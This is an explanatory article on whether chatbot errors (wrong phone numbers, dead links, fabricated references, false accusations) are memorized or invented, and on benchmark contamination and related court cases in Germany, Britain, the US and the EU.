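chance = (numbers in use) / (numbers that fit the format)

British mobile numbers begin with 07 and have nine more digits, which allows a billion numbers. At 1.3 mobile lines per person, the country's roughly 69 million people would have about 90 million numbers, so a random number would have about a 9 percent chance of being in use. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and begin with 6 or 7, which allows 200 million. At the same rate, Spain's roughly 49 million people would have about 64 million numbers, and the chance would be about 32 percent. The true chances may be higher, because operators issue numbers in blocks and a model is likely to start with digits that are common in real numbers.

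A chatbot that made up 100 Spanish mobile numbers would therefore give out about 32 that belonged to real people. Made-up numbers are likely to make the news only when they reach somebody, so a single incident is weak evidence of copying. The train company case alone could be due to chance.

Repeated incidents with the same number are much harder to explain by chance. If chatbots give out N random numbers from M possibilities, then as long as N is much smaller than M,

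numbers given out k times ≈ Nᵏ / (k! × Mᵏ⁻¹)

Suppose chatbots have given Spanish users a million random mobile numbers, so N is 1 million and M is 200 million. About 2,500 numbers would come up twice and about four would come up three times. The chance of at least one number coming up four times would be about 1 in 200.

In *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono...*, Pérez Colomé (2026) reports that Fernando, a Spanish engineer, received at least eight calls or messages meant for businesses between August and October 2026. The first was from an angry customer of an online pharmacy, who sent him a screenshot of Google's Gemini Flash giving his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Others asked about laser treatment, a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes and where to bring a car for cleaning. Where Fernando could confirm the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash, but in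 one case ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian man looking for work as a cook. Even if only four of the contacts came from chatbots, randomly generated digits would be a poor explanation.

The models could still have produced the same number many times without memorizing it. The calculation assumes that all numbers are equally likely, but a language model may be more likely to generate digits that look typical of a telephone number. Models from two companies would have to share this bias, however, which makes a common source more likely. The callers wanted unrelated businesses, so a single shop's contact page would not easily explain the pattern. A sample number in a popular website template would fit better, though this is only a guess.

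The source is much clearer in another case. Futurism reports that people from several South American countries contacted Rob Price, a Business Insider journalist, because Meta AI had given them his work number as its own. The assistant had told one user to save the number to add it to WhatsApp groups. Price had included his number in about 300 articles that mentioned Facebook, so readers could send him tips. A Meta spokesperson told him the company had trained the assistant on publicly available information online.

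This is the strongest of the three cases for a misplaced copy. The same number came up repeatedly, and Price can point to hundreds of public pages where it appeared next to the name of a Meta product, as the correct number for contacting him. But he could not get the assistant to produce the number himself, and the messages stopped after he contacted Meta. Nobody outside the company has shown that his articles were in the training data.

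### Memory or live search

A chatbot that gives a user a telephone number from the public web may have memorized it during training or found it in a web search while answering. The difference matters for data protection law because a company can remove a page from its search results much more easily than it can remove a number from a model's weights.

How often chatbots search varies greatly. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 user prompts to four models that could decide for themselves whether to search:

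| Model | Prompts that led to a web search (percent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 14 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 58 |
| Grok-4.3 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83 |

The instructions that a company gives its model also affect how often it searches. When the researchers gave the older o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 of the prompts instead of 634. The rate also varied by subject in conversations donated by users, where questions about travel led to a search more often than questions about health.

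A chatbot may have run a search even if its answer contains no link. Amani and colleagues found claims that came from search results the chatbot had not cited. A chatbot can also write a claim from memory and then attach a document that seems to match. Rao and colleagues, who studied links in chatbot answers, cite a 2024 finding by Wallat and colleagues that up to 57 percent of citations in search-based answers were added this way.

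A live search is plausible in the train company case because a request for contact details is an obvious reason to look something up. The 300 articles could have supplied Price's number through training or a search. His theory is that Meta's model learned it in training, and the spokesperson's reply is consistent with that but does not exclude a search. In Fernando's case, a page in Google's search results could explain Gemini's answers, and ChatGPT could have found the same page or memorized an older copy. Amani and colleagues did not study Gemini or Meta AI, so we can't use their rates to estimate how often either one searches.

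The most direct test would be to ask the same model the same questions many times with web search off. If the number still appeared, it would have to come from the weights, either as a memory or as a strong preference for certain digits. If it appeared only with search on, the search results would be the likely source. Developers can often run this test through a company's API, but companies update their models frequently, and the version that gave out the number may no longer be available.

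### Dead links

Chatbots also give web addresses that don't work. A dead link may look made up, but the page may have existed when the model's training data were collected or when a search engine last visited it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated these possibilities with the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. They called a link "stale" if it was dead but the archive had a copy, and "hallucinated" if it was dead and the archive had no record of it:

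hallucinated links = dead links − stale links

They checked answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English from ten systems, all of which could search the web. Two of the ten were deep research agents, which carry out many searches and write a long report. A link counted as dead if the site returned an error or did not respond. The researchers did not count replies that denied access, because these usually come from working sites that block automated visitors. These are the results for six of the systems:

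| System | Links | Dead (percent) | No archive record (percent) | Archived (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

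Across all ten systems, between 3 and 13 percent of the links were dead and had no archive record. Newer models have since replaced all of these systems.

Rao and colleagues interpret archived dead links as a sign that a system searched but used an outdated index. This is plausible, but a model could also have memorized the address from training text before the page disappeared, because the archive shows only that the page once existed. At most 6.6 percent of any system's links were both dead and archived, which limits how many could be exact copies of addresses that have since gone dead.

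A dead link with no archive record is more likely to be invented or recombined. Rao and colleagues suggest that deep research agents may blend the addresses of pages they have visited into plausible new ones. A real address with one wrong character would also have no record, as would a real page that the archive never saved. The researchers call their rates of hallucinated links lower bounds, but unsaved pages would inflate them.

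Four OpenAI models, including the two in the last rows of the table, produced about 110 dead links in total, none of which had an archive record. If the models had been reproducing old addresses from their training data or copying them from an outdated index, the archive should have had at least some of the pages. The dead links were therefore probably new combinations of familiar parts, such as a real site's name with an invented page.

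In a second test, Rao and colleagues asked three newer models 2,177 expert-written questions in 32 fields and collected 168,021 links. Overall, 8.2 percent were dead, with rates ranging from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. This time, they took the links from the search tools' records, not from the text of the answers, so most of the dead links presumably came from the search indexes rather than the models. A rate of several percent can evidently arise without any hallucination, so a dead link alone is poor evidence that a model made something up.

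### Letting models check their own links

Rao and colleagues also tested whether models could correct their links before answering. They wrote a short program called urlhealth, which visits an address and classifies it. If the site returns a "not found" error, urlhealth looks up the address in the Wayback Machine and labels it dead or probably hallucinated. If the site returns another error or doesn't respond, urlhealth labels the address unknown.

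Three models answered 435 of the expert-written questions with access to the program. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could check links while they searched and wrote, and replace any that failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer and then checked the links, because Google's interface did not allow both at once.

| Model | Dead links without urlhealth (percent) | Dead links in final answers with urlhealth (percent) |
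|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 |

The models still proposed some bad links along the way. Of the links GPT-5.1 proposed, 1.8 percent were probably hallucinated, but it removed most of the bad ones before giving its final answer.

The final rates look better than they are because urlhealth could not classify 10 to 20 percent of the proposed links. Rao and colleagues opened 600 similar links from the earlier test in a real browser and found that 11 percent were dead. If the same share applies here, the unclassified links would add roughly one to two percentage points of dead links, and all three models would still show a large improvement.

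Access to urlhealth did not always eliminate bad links. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5-nano used the program but often proposed the same bad links again after they had been flagged. In its final answers, 7.5 percent of the links were not live, and 48 hallucinated links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

Urlhealth also checks only whether a page exists, so if a model replaces an invented address with a working page that doesn't support its claim, the program will accept the new link.

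## Test questions and errors that leak into the training text

Contamination is the presence in training data of material that should not be there. It can lead researchers to mistake memorized text for something the model produced itself. A model may seem to work out the answer to a test question when it has memorized the answer from a leaked copy. It may also seem to invent a falsehood that it copied from an error in the training data, including errors made by earlier models.

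### Completing half a question

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for memorized test questions by giving a model the first part of a maths problem and checking whether it completed the problem word for word and then answered correctly. In one example, the prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, completed the original question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question.

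That problem comes from MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 math problems. The table shows how often two models, given the first 60 percent of a problem, produced the rest exactly. AMC and AIME are American school math contests.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (percent) | Llama 3.1 8B (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
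| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the shortened MATH-500 problems, but only 2 percent of those from LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model. A general ability to guess how problems end would have helped with both sets. The comparison with new problems is essential because some endings are easy to guess. When given 80 percent of each problem, Llama completed 17.8 percent of the MATH-500 problems, and Qwen2.5-Math completed 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems.

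This contamination may explain why, in earlier studies, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. In this kind of training, a program normally rewards a model for good answers. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They conclude that the random rewards had led Qwen to retrieve memorized answers. That is plausible, but the new problems were long calculations, which differ from the contest problems in MATH-500 in other ways besides being new.

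Even a small amount of test data in the training text can measurably affect a model. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes small models trained on web text with different numbers of copies of the MATH test set. With one copy, the models predicted the test text better than the estimated limit for training on clean text. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect.

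Sometimes a model's working shows that it memorized an answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an AIME problem about random sets of divisors of 2025. The correct probability is 109/128, and the contest asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, 237. Claude miscounted the sets by one and got 27,903/32,768, which would make the sum 60,671, but it still gave 237 as its answer.

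Anthropic then searched its training data and found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by models. Its filters had removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test, and documents in which more than 40 percent of the 20-token sequences matched a test. A reworded question can pass both filters. This case is unusually strong evidence of copying because the developer could search the training data for the source.

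Outsiders who have a model's weights can try a more elaborate test. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) train the model further, rewarding it for reconstructing the second part of a text from the first. They expect text the model has already seen to be easier to reconstruct. They tested this on a model they had trained on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024, with the 2025 problems as unseen text. The method separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.727 for sampling completions without the extra training. Some of that success could come from differences between contest years. On Wikipedia articles chosen to minimize differences between seen and unseen text, the AUROC was only 0.606.

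### Remembered bug fixes

SWE-bench tests whether models can repair software. Each task is a real issue, such as a bug report, from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI published a 500-task subset, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. The projects' code, discussions and fixes are all public, so a training corpus could easily include them.

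Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 did best:

| Source of the issues | Correct file, all issues (percent) | Correct file, issues without file paths or import lines (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 70 |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59 | 50 |
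| Seven other popular projects | 55 | 47 |

A model that knows how a project is organized can often infer the right file. This useful skill probably explains much of o3's success on the newer issues. The 20-point gap between the first two rows of the last column suggests that o3 also remembered particular tasks. However, some of the newer issues may concern files that the projects added or moved after o3 was trained.

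Liang and colleagues also gave eight models the lines just before each piece of code that the original fix had changed. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed piece word for word in 31.6 percent of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7 percent. They reported this test only for SWE-bench Verified, so the results can't be compared with another benchmark to estimate how many matches were short, predictable changes that a model could guess.

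In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. Second, every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for some tasks.

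The two problems make each other worse. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. A programmer who solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails, while a model that remembers the original fix passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that wasn't mentioned, and the model's reasoning included approximately which software version had introduced it.

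To look for more examples, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, wrote out details of the description and the fix. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have leaked them, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many tasks each model had memorized.

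In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Human experts revealed each issue a little at a time and recorded when a model supplied details they had not yet shown. Every model did so for more than 65 percent of the tasks. That figure includes naming the affected file, which a model can sometimes infer. For more than 18 percent of the tasks, the models recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests, which are much harder to infer.

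Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects without changing what the code does. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. The models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguises did not lower success on tasks created after the models' release, so the models had evidently relied on familiarity with the older projects rather than simply being confused by the misleading new names. Some of that familiarity is general knowledge of well-known software, so the drop doesn't measure memorized fixes alone.

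OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its models could not reproduce a complete fix from that benchmark. It withdrew the recommendation later in 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

### Canary strings

Benchmark authors can help developers keep test files out of training data by putting a *canary string*, a long random code, in every file. Developers can then delete any document that contains the string. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the practice in 2022, and other benchmarks reused or extended its string.

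A canary string is almost ideal for detecting memorization. The BIG-bench canary has 32 hexadecimal digits and more than 10³⁶ possible values, so a model that recites it must have learned it. A short package name can't provide that certainty, because a model could produce one by chance. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, several models have reproduced the BIG-bench string, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

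However, a model that recites the string may not have trained on the test questions, because it could have learned the string from blog posts and discussions about benchmarks. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* treats the recital as a sign that Google probably trained on a broad range of benchmark data. Google has since confirmed that it removes text containing the benchmark questions, rather than filtering by canary. If that filter works, Gemini could know the string without having seen many of the questions.

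The evidence against GPT-4 is stronger because the model recalled more than the canary string. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a test in which the base version of GPT-4 perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 benchmark tasks.

Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain, since Anthropic deleted documents containing the BIG-bench canary before training it. Perhaps the filter missed some copies because of unusual formatting, a problem Anthropic found with other test documents. A model that can't recite the canary may still have seen the questions, because anyone can copy a question without the canary.

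### From a scanning error to GPT-3 and back

Unlike a leaked test answer, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" was wrong before any language model learned it. It came from faulty scans of two-column papers from the 1950s.

The phrase has a second origin. Snoswell and colleagues found it in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique. Retraction Watch reports that the publisher MDPI later corrected the phrase in another paper to "scanning electron microscopy", which supports this explanation.

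Both origins are older than GPT-3, which came out in 2020. In completion tests by Snoswell and colleagues, GPT-3 reproduced the phrase and the older GPT-2 did not, which they took as a clue to when the error entered the training data. Model size could also explain the difference, since GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2 and can memorize rarer text. The tests used snippets of the scanned papers, the passages most likely to bring out the phrase, so they show whether a model can produce it, which may rarely happen in ordinary use.

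By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase, which had become more common during the 2020s. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, suggested that a model had written the phrase and that a network of fraudulent authors had then plagiarized the text. In that case, the phrase would have passed from the training corpus to a model and back into published text. But most of the papers Magazinov found had authors from Iran, so mistranslation or copying between papers could also explain them. Neither investigation shows that a model wrote any particular paper.

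Publishers were slow to remove the error. Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024. Elsevier at first defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" and only later issued a correction. Papers that remain online can enter the next training corpus, as can news stories that explain the mistake. A corpus search for the phrase would count those stories as matches, even though a newer model could learn from them that the phrase is nonsense.

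### False references that return to the corpus

A false reference can originate with a model. A chatbot makes up a reference, an author includes it in a paper without checking it, and the paper ends up in a later training corpus. At the rate İlter found in his re-audit of survey papers about language models, a million references would include about 1,400 false ones. Surveys of this field may not be typical, though, and some of the errors may not have come from a model.

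A model is unlikely to reproduce a false reference in full if it appears in only one paper. Models seldom memorize a long string from a single exposure, and GPT-4.1 reliably recalled only heavily cited references. The risk is greater if other authors copy the false reference, or if a chatbot gives it to many people. Recombinations, which made up most of the false references İlter found, could also do harm by adding training examples that pair a real title with the wrong authors.

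The AIME answers in Anthropic's corpus show that text written by models reaches later training data. To prove that a particular false reference passed from one model's output into a later model's training data through a publication, researchers would need a record of the first model's output, a dated publication that repeats it, and access to the later model's corpus. İlter's audit provides only the publications.

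### Why the date of the corpus matters

Once false references circulate in this way, a later model can copy a reference that an earlier model invented. Suppose two models each produce 100 false references. The first copies 10 from its training text and invents 90. Authors publish 15 of the invented references, and the second model copies those 15 and the original 10, then invents another 75. The share of copies has risen from 10 to 25 percent, although the second model makes no more errors than the first.

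A proxy corpus that is newer than the model can falsely show the same rise, because it may include papers that copied their references from the model. Researchers can avoid this by counting only documents that existed before the model's training cutoff.

If one model's invention appears online and a later model repeats it, researchers can't always tell from the dates whether the later model copied it or made the same guess. Two models can invent the same thing independently, as may have happened with the false package names that Churilov's five models shared. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the later model without the pages that contain the invention.

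The best available figure for copied package names is at most 38 percent, for OLMo. It comes from a corpus assembled in 2023, when the web contained far less text written by chatbots. Repeating the search with a newer OLMo model and that model's corpus could give a higher figure, even if the newer model were no more likely to copy.

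## How courts and regulators treat copied and invented output

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, so a publisher who sues over a chatbot's answer has to show that it copied the publisher's words. Defamation law protects reputations against false statements. An invented accusation can do as much harm as one copied from a web page, so the person accused doesn't have to show where the model got it. European data protection law can apply to both copied and invented output because it restricts the use of real personal details and requires personal data to be accurate.

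A distorted copy can lead to more than one legal claim. If a chatbot recites a song with some lines changed and names the real lyricist, the unchanged lines may infringe copyright, and the lyricist may object to being credited with the altered ones. The Munich Regional Court heard both kinds of claim in GEMA v OpenAI.

### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, which licenses music in Germany for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". LG München I ruled mostly in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. Its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that the lyrics were in the training data of the models at issue, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA therefore had to prove only that the models had retained them.

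GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were or how its second verse went. The chatbot ran no web search, so the words had to come from the model's weights. The lawyers put some of the questions to customized versions of ChatGPT whose instructions described the chatbot as an expert who knew all song lyrics and could give them correctly and in full. The court compared the answers with the original lyrics and concluded that the models had memorized the songs.

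OpenAI argued that a model stores no particular text, only relationships between words learned from the whole corpus. It also said that the answers were inconsistent and that GEMA had provoked them by trying its prompts repeatedly. The court held that nobody has to identify a separate record of a song inside the model. According to the law firm CMS, it was enough that the model could produce recognizable lyrics, even if they existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. The court accepted that a user who provokes an output may be responsible for it instead of the operator, but not when the prompts are as simple as GEMA's.

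The court also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). A rough calculation supports this. If a model that had never seen a song could guess each next word correctly half the time, a high estimate for anything but a repetitive refrain, it would produce a particular 50-word verse about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. But it would get a three-word phrase right once in eight attempts, so length doesn't rule out coincidence for short fabrications.

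ChatGPT had returned altered versions of the songs. GEMA argued that the models had memorized the full lyrics exactly, and that the random choice of tokens had introduced the errors, which it called hallucinations. This argument is only partly convincing, because a model's single most probable output can also differ slightly from the original, as in the *Great Gatsby* test described earlier. Some of the changes may therefore have come from imperfect memorization. The court's order applies whatever the cause, since it forbids OpenAI to output the lyrics in whole, in part or in altered form.

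GEMA argued that crediting songwriters with lines that OpenAI's models had altered was a false statement of fact and violated the songwriters' personality rights. The court dismissed this claim, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports. OpenAI was still liable for the lyrics its models had copied.

The ruling is not final. HLC's case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists an appeal as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik argues that the court mistook an incidental effect of training for copying, and that this mistake undermines the European exception for text and data mining. That exception lets software analyse lawfully accessible works unless the rights-holder objects.

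### Whether the model itself is a copy

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, a photo agency, sued the company behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim over the training because it could not show that any training had happened in the United Kingdom. The remaining question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge held that it was not, because the weights do not store or reproduce the photographs.

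The two courts reached conflicting decisions partly because they had different evidence. Getty did not try to prove that the weights held particular photographs. It argued that it only needed to show that making the model would have infringed copyright if Stability had done so in Britain. GEMA, by contrast, compared lyrics from a model's output with the originals. In December 2025, the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

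Getty won a small part of its case under trade mark law. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes added a Getty or iStock watermark to the images they generated. The pictures were new, but the copied watermarks falsely credited them to the agency. Getty could sue over this without proving that the pictures resembled any of its own.

In July 2026, the Munich court extended its reasoning to music in GEMA's second case, against the song generator Suno. The operative part of the judgment, LG München I (2026), covers five musical works and the refrain of a sixth. According to Conventus Law, a legal news service, the court held that a model has memorized a work if its parameters retain at least part of the work's content, even inexactly, beyond the patterns that models normally extract. Suno had argued that its model lacked the capacity to store its training data. The court replied that GEMA's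 claim concerned only six works, and that research links retention to how often a work appears in the training set. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard detail.

This looser test matters for fabrications because most of those that have a source copy it inexactly. It also brings the law closer to cases where memorization is hard to tell apart from ordinary learning. A court that accepts partial content has to decide how much of a resemblance comes from the song itself and how much from conventions it shares with hundreds of others.

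American courts have not settled when an AI model contains a copy of a work. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) report that more than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI are pending in the country. They expect judges to find that a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. This test is narrower than the position Cooper took with Grimmelmann in 2024, which did not depend on extraction. Under the narrower test, Llama 3.1 would probably contain a copy of the first Harry Potter novel, which researchers extracted almost whole, but not of *Sandman Slim*. Lemley and Cooper call the likely outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though he had no clients when the article appeared.

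### Copying and invention in one complaint

Publishers have sued over copied and invented output in the same lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached 100 examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced long passages of its articles. The complaint also describes articles that models invented and attributed to the Times, including a January 2020 story on a possible link between orange juice and a type of lymphoma. The Times argues that such inventions damage its trade marks because readers associate its name with accurate reporting. OpenAI responded that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to obtain the copied passages. In April 2025, a federal judge allowed the main copyright claims to proceed.

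Advance Local Media and more than a dozen other publishers brought a similar case against Cohere, a Canadian developer, in February 2025. They allege that its chatbot copies and closely summarizes their articles and attributes invented ones to them. When asked for a *Guardian* article about survivors of the attack on the Nova music festival in Israel, the chatbot produced text that mixed in details of a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia. The shared word "Nova" suggests that it recombined material about the two attacks. In November 2025, a judge refused to dismiss the claims over summaries and false attribution.

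In these complaints, copying is harder for the publishers to prove than invention. They have to match outputs to their articles and answer the objection that they forced the result, whereas they can prove that an article is invented just by searching their own archives.

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, Like Company v Google, shows how invention can weaken a copying claim. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites, one of which reported in July 2023 that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's Gemini to summarize the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that Gemini described a special pool and mentioned critics of the plan, neither of which was in the article. Gemini said the pool would be 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep and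 would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. These figures are inconsistent, since a pool with those dimensions and a level floor would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, an independent adviser to the court, proposed how the judges should decide (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). European law gives press publishers a right over the online use of their articles. In his view, this right protects the way an article is written but not the facts in it. According to the court's press release, a chatbot's answer can infringe the right if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognizably that the user no longer needs the original (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

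Rijo reports that the dolphin summary probably fails this test. Gemini generated the false details itself, so they were not copied from the publisher. A more accurate summary would have been better evidence for Like Company, at least if it had kept the article's wording. Press publishers' rights therefore give a chatbot operator no reason to prevent fabrication, and any remedy for a false summary has to come from another area of law.

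Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations. The court had not set a date for the judgment when *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported on the opinion.

### False accusations

Search engines have had some protection in Germany because they direct users to other people's statements. In 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled that this protection does not cover AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. The summaries had wrongly linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. The court held Google directly liable, which Google confirmed in June 2026 it would appeal, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Who's responsible when AI lies?* (2026). JetStream Security, a software vendor, quotes the court as calling the summaries "independent, new, and substantive statements".

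That description fits invention and recombination well but fits a copied falsehood awkwardly. If a false allegation was already on a web page, only the wording of the summary would be new. A falsehood's origin could matter even more in the United States, where Section 230, a federal law, shields online services from liability for information that someone else provided. A company might invoke it for an accusation its chatbot copied, but would have much more trouble doing so for one the chatbot made up.

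Showing that a model composes new text from patterns helps developers in copyright cases, but in defamation cases it makes the disputed statement look like the developer's own.

Google used a different defence when Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued it because its models had falsely connected him with sexual assault allegations and a white nationalist. Dataconomy's *Google says Robby Starbuck induced AI hallucinations in defamation case* (2025) reports that Google asked the court in November 2025 to dismiss the case, arguing that his claims resulted from misuse of its tools. OpenAI made a similar objection when it said GEMA had provoked the lyrics. Both objections are weaker the plainer the prompts were.

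### The duty of accuracy

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Its text makes no exception for machine-generated data. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb cited this duty in a complaint about ChatGPT to Norway's data protection authority. A Norwegian man had asked the chatbot who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. The crimes were invented, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

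The real details make the story more believable and easier to connect with him. They also raise a separate privacy question, because a model that states a private person's home town may have memorized it, though it may also have guessed. Nobody outside OpenAI can search the training data to check. The complaint doesn't depend on the answer, since the accuracy duty covers the false statement wherever it came from.

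Whether an accusation was memorized or invented matters more for correcting the error, because an invented accusation has no source page that a developer could delete from the training data. OpenAI can block an answer about a named person, and noyb reported that newer versions of ChatGPT, which could search the web, no longer gave the story. But noyb argues that a block only hides false data, which may remain in the model. That argument is stronger for a memorized falsehood than for an invented one, because if the model composed the story from common associations, the weights may hold nothing that counts as a record about this man.

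Developers can reply that a text generator produces likely continuations, not a register of facts, and that they warn users about mistakes. noyb answers that a disclaimer does not make false personal data accurate. Both points have some force. A warning tells readers to check the answer, but it doesn't help the person the answer describes, who may never learn that anyone received it. Regulators face another difficulty when a generator gives the wrong telephone number for a business, because the number may be accurate personal data about someone else.

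### Which tests could persuade a court

English and American civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A German judge has to be personally convinced, with enough certainty for practical purposes but not necessarily free of all doubt. Many scientific methods for detecting copying would not meet either standard on their own.

Suppose a test flags 90 percent of copied answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of invented ones. If 20 of 100 suspicious answers are copies, the test will flag 18 of them and 8 of the 80 invented ones. A flagged answer then has a 69 percent chance of being a copy, which makes copying more likely than not but not practically certain. If only 5 of the 100 are copies, the chance falls to 32 percent. A court would need to know how common copying is for that type of output, and nobody has measured this for most types.

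A long match avoids this problem because it is very unlikely to occur by chance. The evidence is strongest when the prompt is simple, web search is turned off, and the text demonstrably existed before the training data ended. Even so, a long match proves only that the model learned the text somewhere. A lyric may appear on hundreds of websites, so a claimant who objects to the use of one particular site would need further evidence.

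For shorter passages, a claimant could add a comparison with texts the model cannot have seen. *Memorization or Lucky Guesses* (2026) tested whether GPT-4 and mT5, an open model, could complete excerpts from thousands of Dutch news articles, using text published after training as a baseline. The models were significantly more likely to complete repeated phrases that were specific to one publication. This could help a newspaper show that a model trained on its pages, but it would be weaker evidence about any single article, since the phrases that recur across a newspaper are mostly editorial boilerplate.

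Confidence measures look less reliable than the Munich judgment suggests. LG München I records as fact that researchers can combine methods such as perplexity and entropy to tell whether an output was memorized, even without the training data. GEMA similarly argued that a model gives memorized words probabilities close to 100 percent. But Wuhrmann and colleagues could not find most of Pythia's high-confidence runs of text in its training data. High confidence can support the evidence of a long match, but a court should not accept it as a substitute.

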